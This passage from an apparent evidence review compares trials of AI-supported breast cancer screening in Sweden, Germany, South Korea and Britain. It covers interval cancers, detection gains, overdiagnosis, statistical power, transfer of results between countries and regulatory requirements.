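MASAI, also in Sweden, is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. According to Larsen and colleagues, the software was Transpara 1.7. One radiologist read the examinations it scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The radiologists could see the AI's findings.

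The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the control group had 1.76, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This result rules out an increase of more than about 18%, which is narrowly within the 20% the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, but it does not establish a decrease. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that were larger than two centimetres or otherwise advanced (38 against 48), but these comparisons were only descriptive.

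Even a trial of this size is too small to confirm a 12% drop. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.00176 + 0.00155) ÷ (0.00176 − 0.00155)² ≈ 590,000 women

MASAI had about 53,000 in each. The researchers themselves acknowledge that the study was not powered to show superiority, as Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports.

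The effect on detection is clearer. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes as just short of significance. For the whole trial, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading in the AI group. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

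That rise in sensitivity only partly reflects fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of screen-detected cancers divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even harmless ones. With 6.4 screen-detected cancers per 1,000 and no change in interval cancers, sensitivity would still have reached about 78%, which accounts for roughly two thirds of the rise.

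Overdiagnosis therefore remains possible. Screening in the AI group found about 74 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by about 11. The other 60 or so might have been found at the next screen, later, or never. The European organisation's panel argues for a real benefit, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Screening aims to find such tumours early, but slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm can look the same. Comparing the two groups at the next screening round would help, because the AI group should then have fewer cancers if the AI had merely found them earlier.

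ScreenPoint has not said which countries Transpara's training images came from, so nobody outside the company can tell whether MASAI tested the software in a country that supplied none of them.

### Germany and South Korea

The German study PRAIM is much larger than MASAI but not randomised. It covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, with 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five makers. Vara's software tagged apparently normal examinations. It also had a "safety net", which raised an alert when a radiologist was about to pass a highly suspicious examination as normal. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the viewer with AI, and an examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used that viewer.

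*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports 6.7 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with recall rates of 3.74% and 3.83%, all after statistical adjustment. Before adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and recall was higher in the AI group, at 4.45% against 3.84%. The adjustment was necessary because radiologists used the AI viewer more often for some kinds of examination than for others. The researchers checked their method with a placebo comparison, which should have shown no effect, and found a difference of only 0.8%. But the confidence interval runs from −10% to +12%, too wide to rule out a bias that would account for much of the 17.6% gain in detection.

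The safety net is the most convincing part, because its alerts can be followed to a diagnosis. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted fewer than half of them. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one in eight of the cancers in the AI group. Not all of these are extra cancers, since the other radiologist may have flagged some of the same women. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in the AI group among examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

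PRAIM found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, made up of 0.6 DCIS and 0.4 invasive cancers. The increase in invasive cancers could be due to chance. This makes overdiagnosis a more pressing question than in MASAI, and PRAIM has no interval cancer results to help answer it. Some staff of Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software, co-wrote the study. Vara very probably trained the software partly on German mammograms, so PRAIM is weak evidence about how it would perform in a new country.

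South Korea's AI-STREAM trial tested AI in a different setting, because one radiologist reads each mammogram there. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) covers women in the national programme. The trial enrolled 25,008 women and analysed 24,543, and the radiologists read each mammogram first without AI and then with it (*The AI-STREAM Study*). According to Medical Device Developments, the software was Lunit's and the trial ran at six academic hospitals. Lunit is a Korean company, so the trial tested the software in its home country.

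Medical Economics reports that breast radiologists found 13.8% more cancers with the AI and general radiologists found 26.4% more, without a higher recall rate. Part of that gain might have come from looking twice, since the reading with AI always came second. The same radiologists read with and without AI, so there is no separate group for comparing interval cancers.

| Study | Design | AI | Trained on images from the trial country? | Screen-detected cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | Interval cancers |
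|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI, Scotland | Live extra review, plus simulation | Mia 3 | Possibly, on British images | 10.7 and 9.7 | Awaiting follow-up |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Three readings of every woman | Lunit 1.1.6 | Probably not | 4.7 and 4.5 | No comparison possible |
| MASAI, Sweden | Randomised | Transpara 1.7 | Undisclosed | 6.4 and 5.0 | 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 |
| PRAIM, Germany | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Vara | Very probably | 6.7 and 5.7 | Not reported |
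| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Same radiologist, without and then with AI | Lunit | Very probably | 13.8% more with AI | No comparison possible |

### Does a trial in one country count in another?

Few countries will run a trial for every product. A country without its own trial can rely on a foreign one for the effect on readers and patients, and check the software's scores and threshold on local mammograms.

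Retrospective validation can directly test the most obvious differences between countries, which are the images and the machines. The effect on detection has also been fairly consistent. MASAI, PRAIM and GEMINI each found between 1.0 and 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000, with three different products, and de Vries and colleagues cite a gain of 1 per 1,000 in Denmark's Capital Region, which now uses AI routinely. Commercial products can also rank mammograms as well as locally made software. Larsen and colleagues note that a model trained in Norway on the programme's own data reached an AUC of 0.925, level with the commercial products tested there. They suggest that accuracy may be nearing its limit, in which case how programmes combine AI with readers would matter more than which model they choose.

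A trial run in a programme's own country also goes out of date quickly. MASAI enrolled its last women in 2022 and published its interval cancer results in 2026, by which time a newer version of the software, Transpara 2.1, was on the market. Even a Swedish programme that installs the current version has to assume that the trial result still applies, and the best support for that assumption is a retrospective comparison of the two versions. If retrospective evidence can support applying a trial result to a new version, it can also help to support applying it to a new country.

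A trial's result may not carry over to another country, because it measures the AI together with its readers and workflow, which differ between countries at least as much as X-ray machines do. The Korean results suggest that specialists gain about half as much from AI as general radiologists do. MASAI compared AI with Swedish double reading at a recall rate of about 2%, whereas Korea and the United States use single reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, replacing one reader with AI added only 0.2 detected cancers per 1,000. The recall rate can also be higher with AI. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports a detection rate of 9.0 per 1,000 with AI and 5.8 without, and recall rates of 6.1% and 5.4%.

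DeepHealth's software shows the danger of skipping the local check. Topol's *Why all mammograms should incorporate* describes an American comparison in which 208,891 women had AI-supported reading and 370,692 did not. Detection was 21.6% higher with the AI, and results were consistent across ancestries and levels of breast density. Yet the product that ranked mammograms poorly in Western Australia probably came from the same company. The versions and image types may have differed, but a programme that bought the software on the American result alone would not have known about the problem.

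On balance, a foreign trial plus a local validation is a reasonable basis for introducing the workflow that was trialled, provided at least one human reads every mammogram. Adding a short live phase, like GEMINI's in Aberdeen, would make this safer. In about seven months, Aberdeen collected enough mammograms flagged only by the AI to estimate, to within about one percentage point, the share of them that arbiters would recall. That resolves most of the uncertainty about workload that remains after a foreign trial, but a service would need several times as many women to measure the number of extra cancers detected well.

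The same evidence is much weaker support for dropping human readers altogether. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports a prospective trial with 31,301 women in which low-risk examinations could go without human reading, which cut the workload by 63.6%. In such a workflow, nobody checks the mammograms the AI clears, so the local programme misses any cancers the AI misses in them.

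### What the authorities ask for

Permission to sell a mammography AI is a separate decision from permission to replace a reader with it. In the United States, the FDA clears most of these products by comparing them with devices already on the market. Its 2026 clearance of Lunit's software as an aid to physicians was based on the software's accuracy on a set of past mammograms. That evidence can show only how well the software ranks mammograms by suspicion of cancer and how its default threshold performs. The FDA did not require a trial showing fewer interval cancers.

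In the European Union, a product needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation, which requires a clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale. The mark does not oblige a screening programme to accept AI in place of a radiologist. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including medical AI that needs outside certification. The data used to develop such a system must reflect the geographical setting where people will use it, as far as its purpose requires. This duty is directly relevant to software from abroad. The Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply to medical devices in late 2026.

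Some European providers have gone further in adopting AI than most national programmes. The hospital that ran ScreenTrustCAD has since replaced one of its two readers with Lunit's software, according to Imaging Technology News (2024), which relies on Lunit's account.

Britain has set the strictest standard of evidence. The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers on screening, and the 2021 review it commissioned from Freeman and colleagues found the evidence too weak to judge how accurate AI was in practice. Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* that the NHS will change its screening only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as the current method. The NHS is now running a trial, EDITH, which started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026. The trial will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast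 cancer screening trial* (2026).

According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), about 30 centres will each use one randomly assigned AI product, and each clinic day will be randomly assigned to one of three groups. The first uses ordinary double reading. In the second, the AI replaces the second reader. In the third, the AI sorts examinations before anyone reads them. One person then reads the low-risk examinations, two read the high-risk ones, and those with very high scores always go to arbitration. At least one person reads every mammogram in all three groups.

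To count as better, AI-supported reading must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a target taken from MASAI. It may add no more than two recalls per 1,000. Many validation studies use five-percentage-point margins on specificity, which would allow about 50 extra false alarms per 1,000 women. The analysis includes women whose mammograms the AI cannot read, so the results will cover the whole service.

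EDITH also includes a retrospective validation. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will run the participating companies' products on its mammograms to find out which works best with each make of X-ray machine. The live comparison cannot show this, because each centre uses only one product. The researchers will also develop a method for monitoring AI after a national rollout.

EDITH's main results will come before the interval cancers are known. Enrolment runs until November 2028 and women in Britain are screened every three years, so complete interval cancer results are unlikely before late 2031. With about 220,000 women per group and 3 interval cancers per 1,000, the smallest fall the trial could detect is about 15%, or somewhat larger once the analysis allows for women being grouped by clinic day. If the true effect is the 12% fall seen in MASAI, EDITH may well fail to detect it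 too. The products will also have changed by then, so the NHS will need retrospective comparisons on stored mammograms to judge whether the results apply to the versions on sale.
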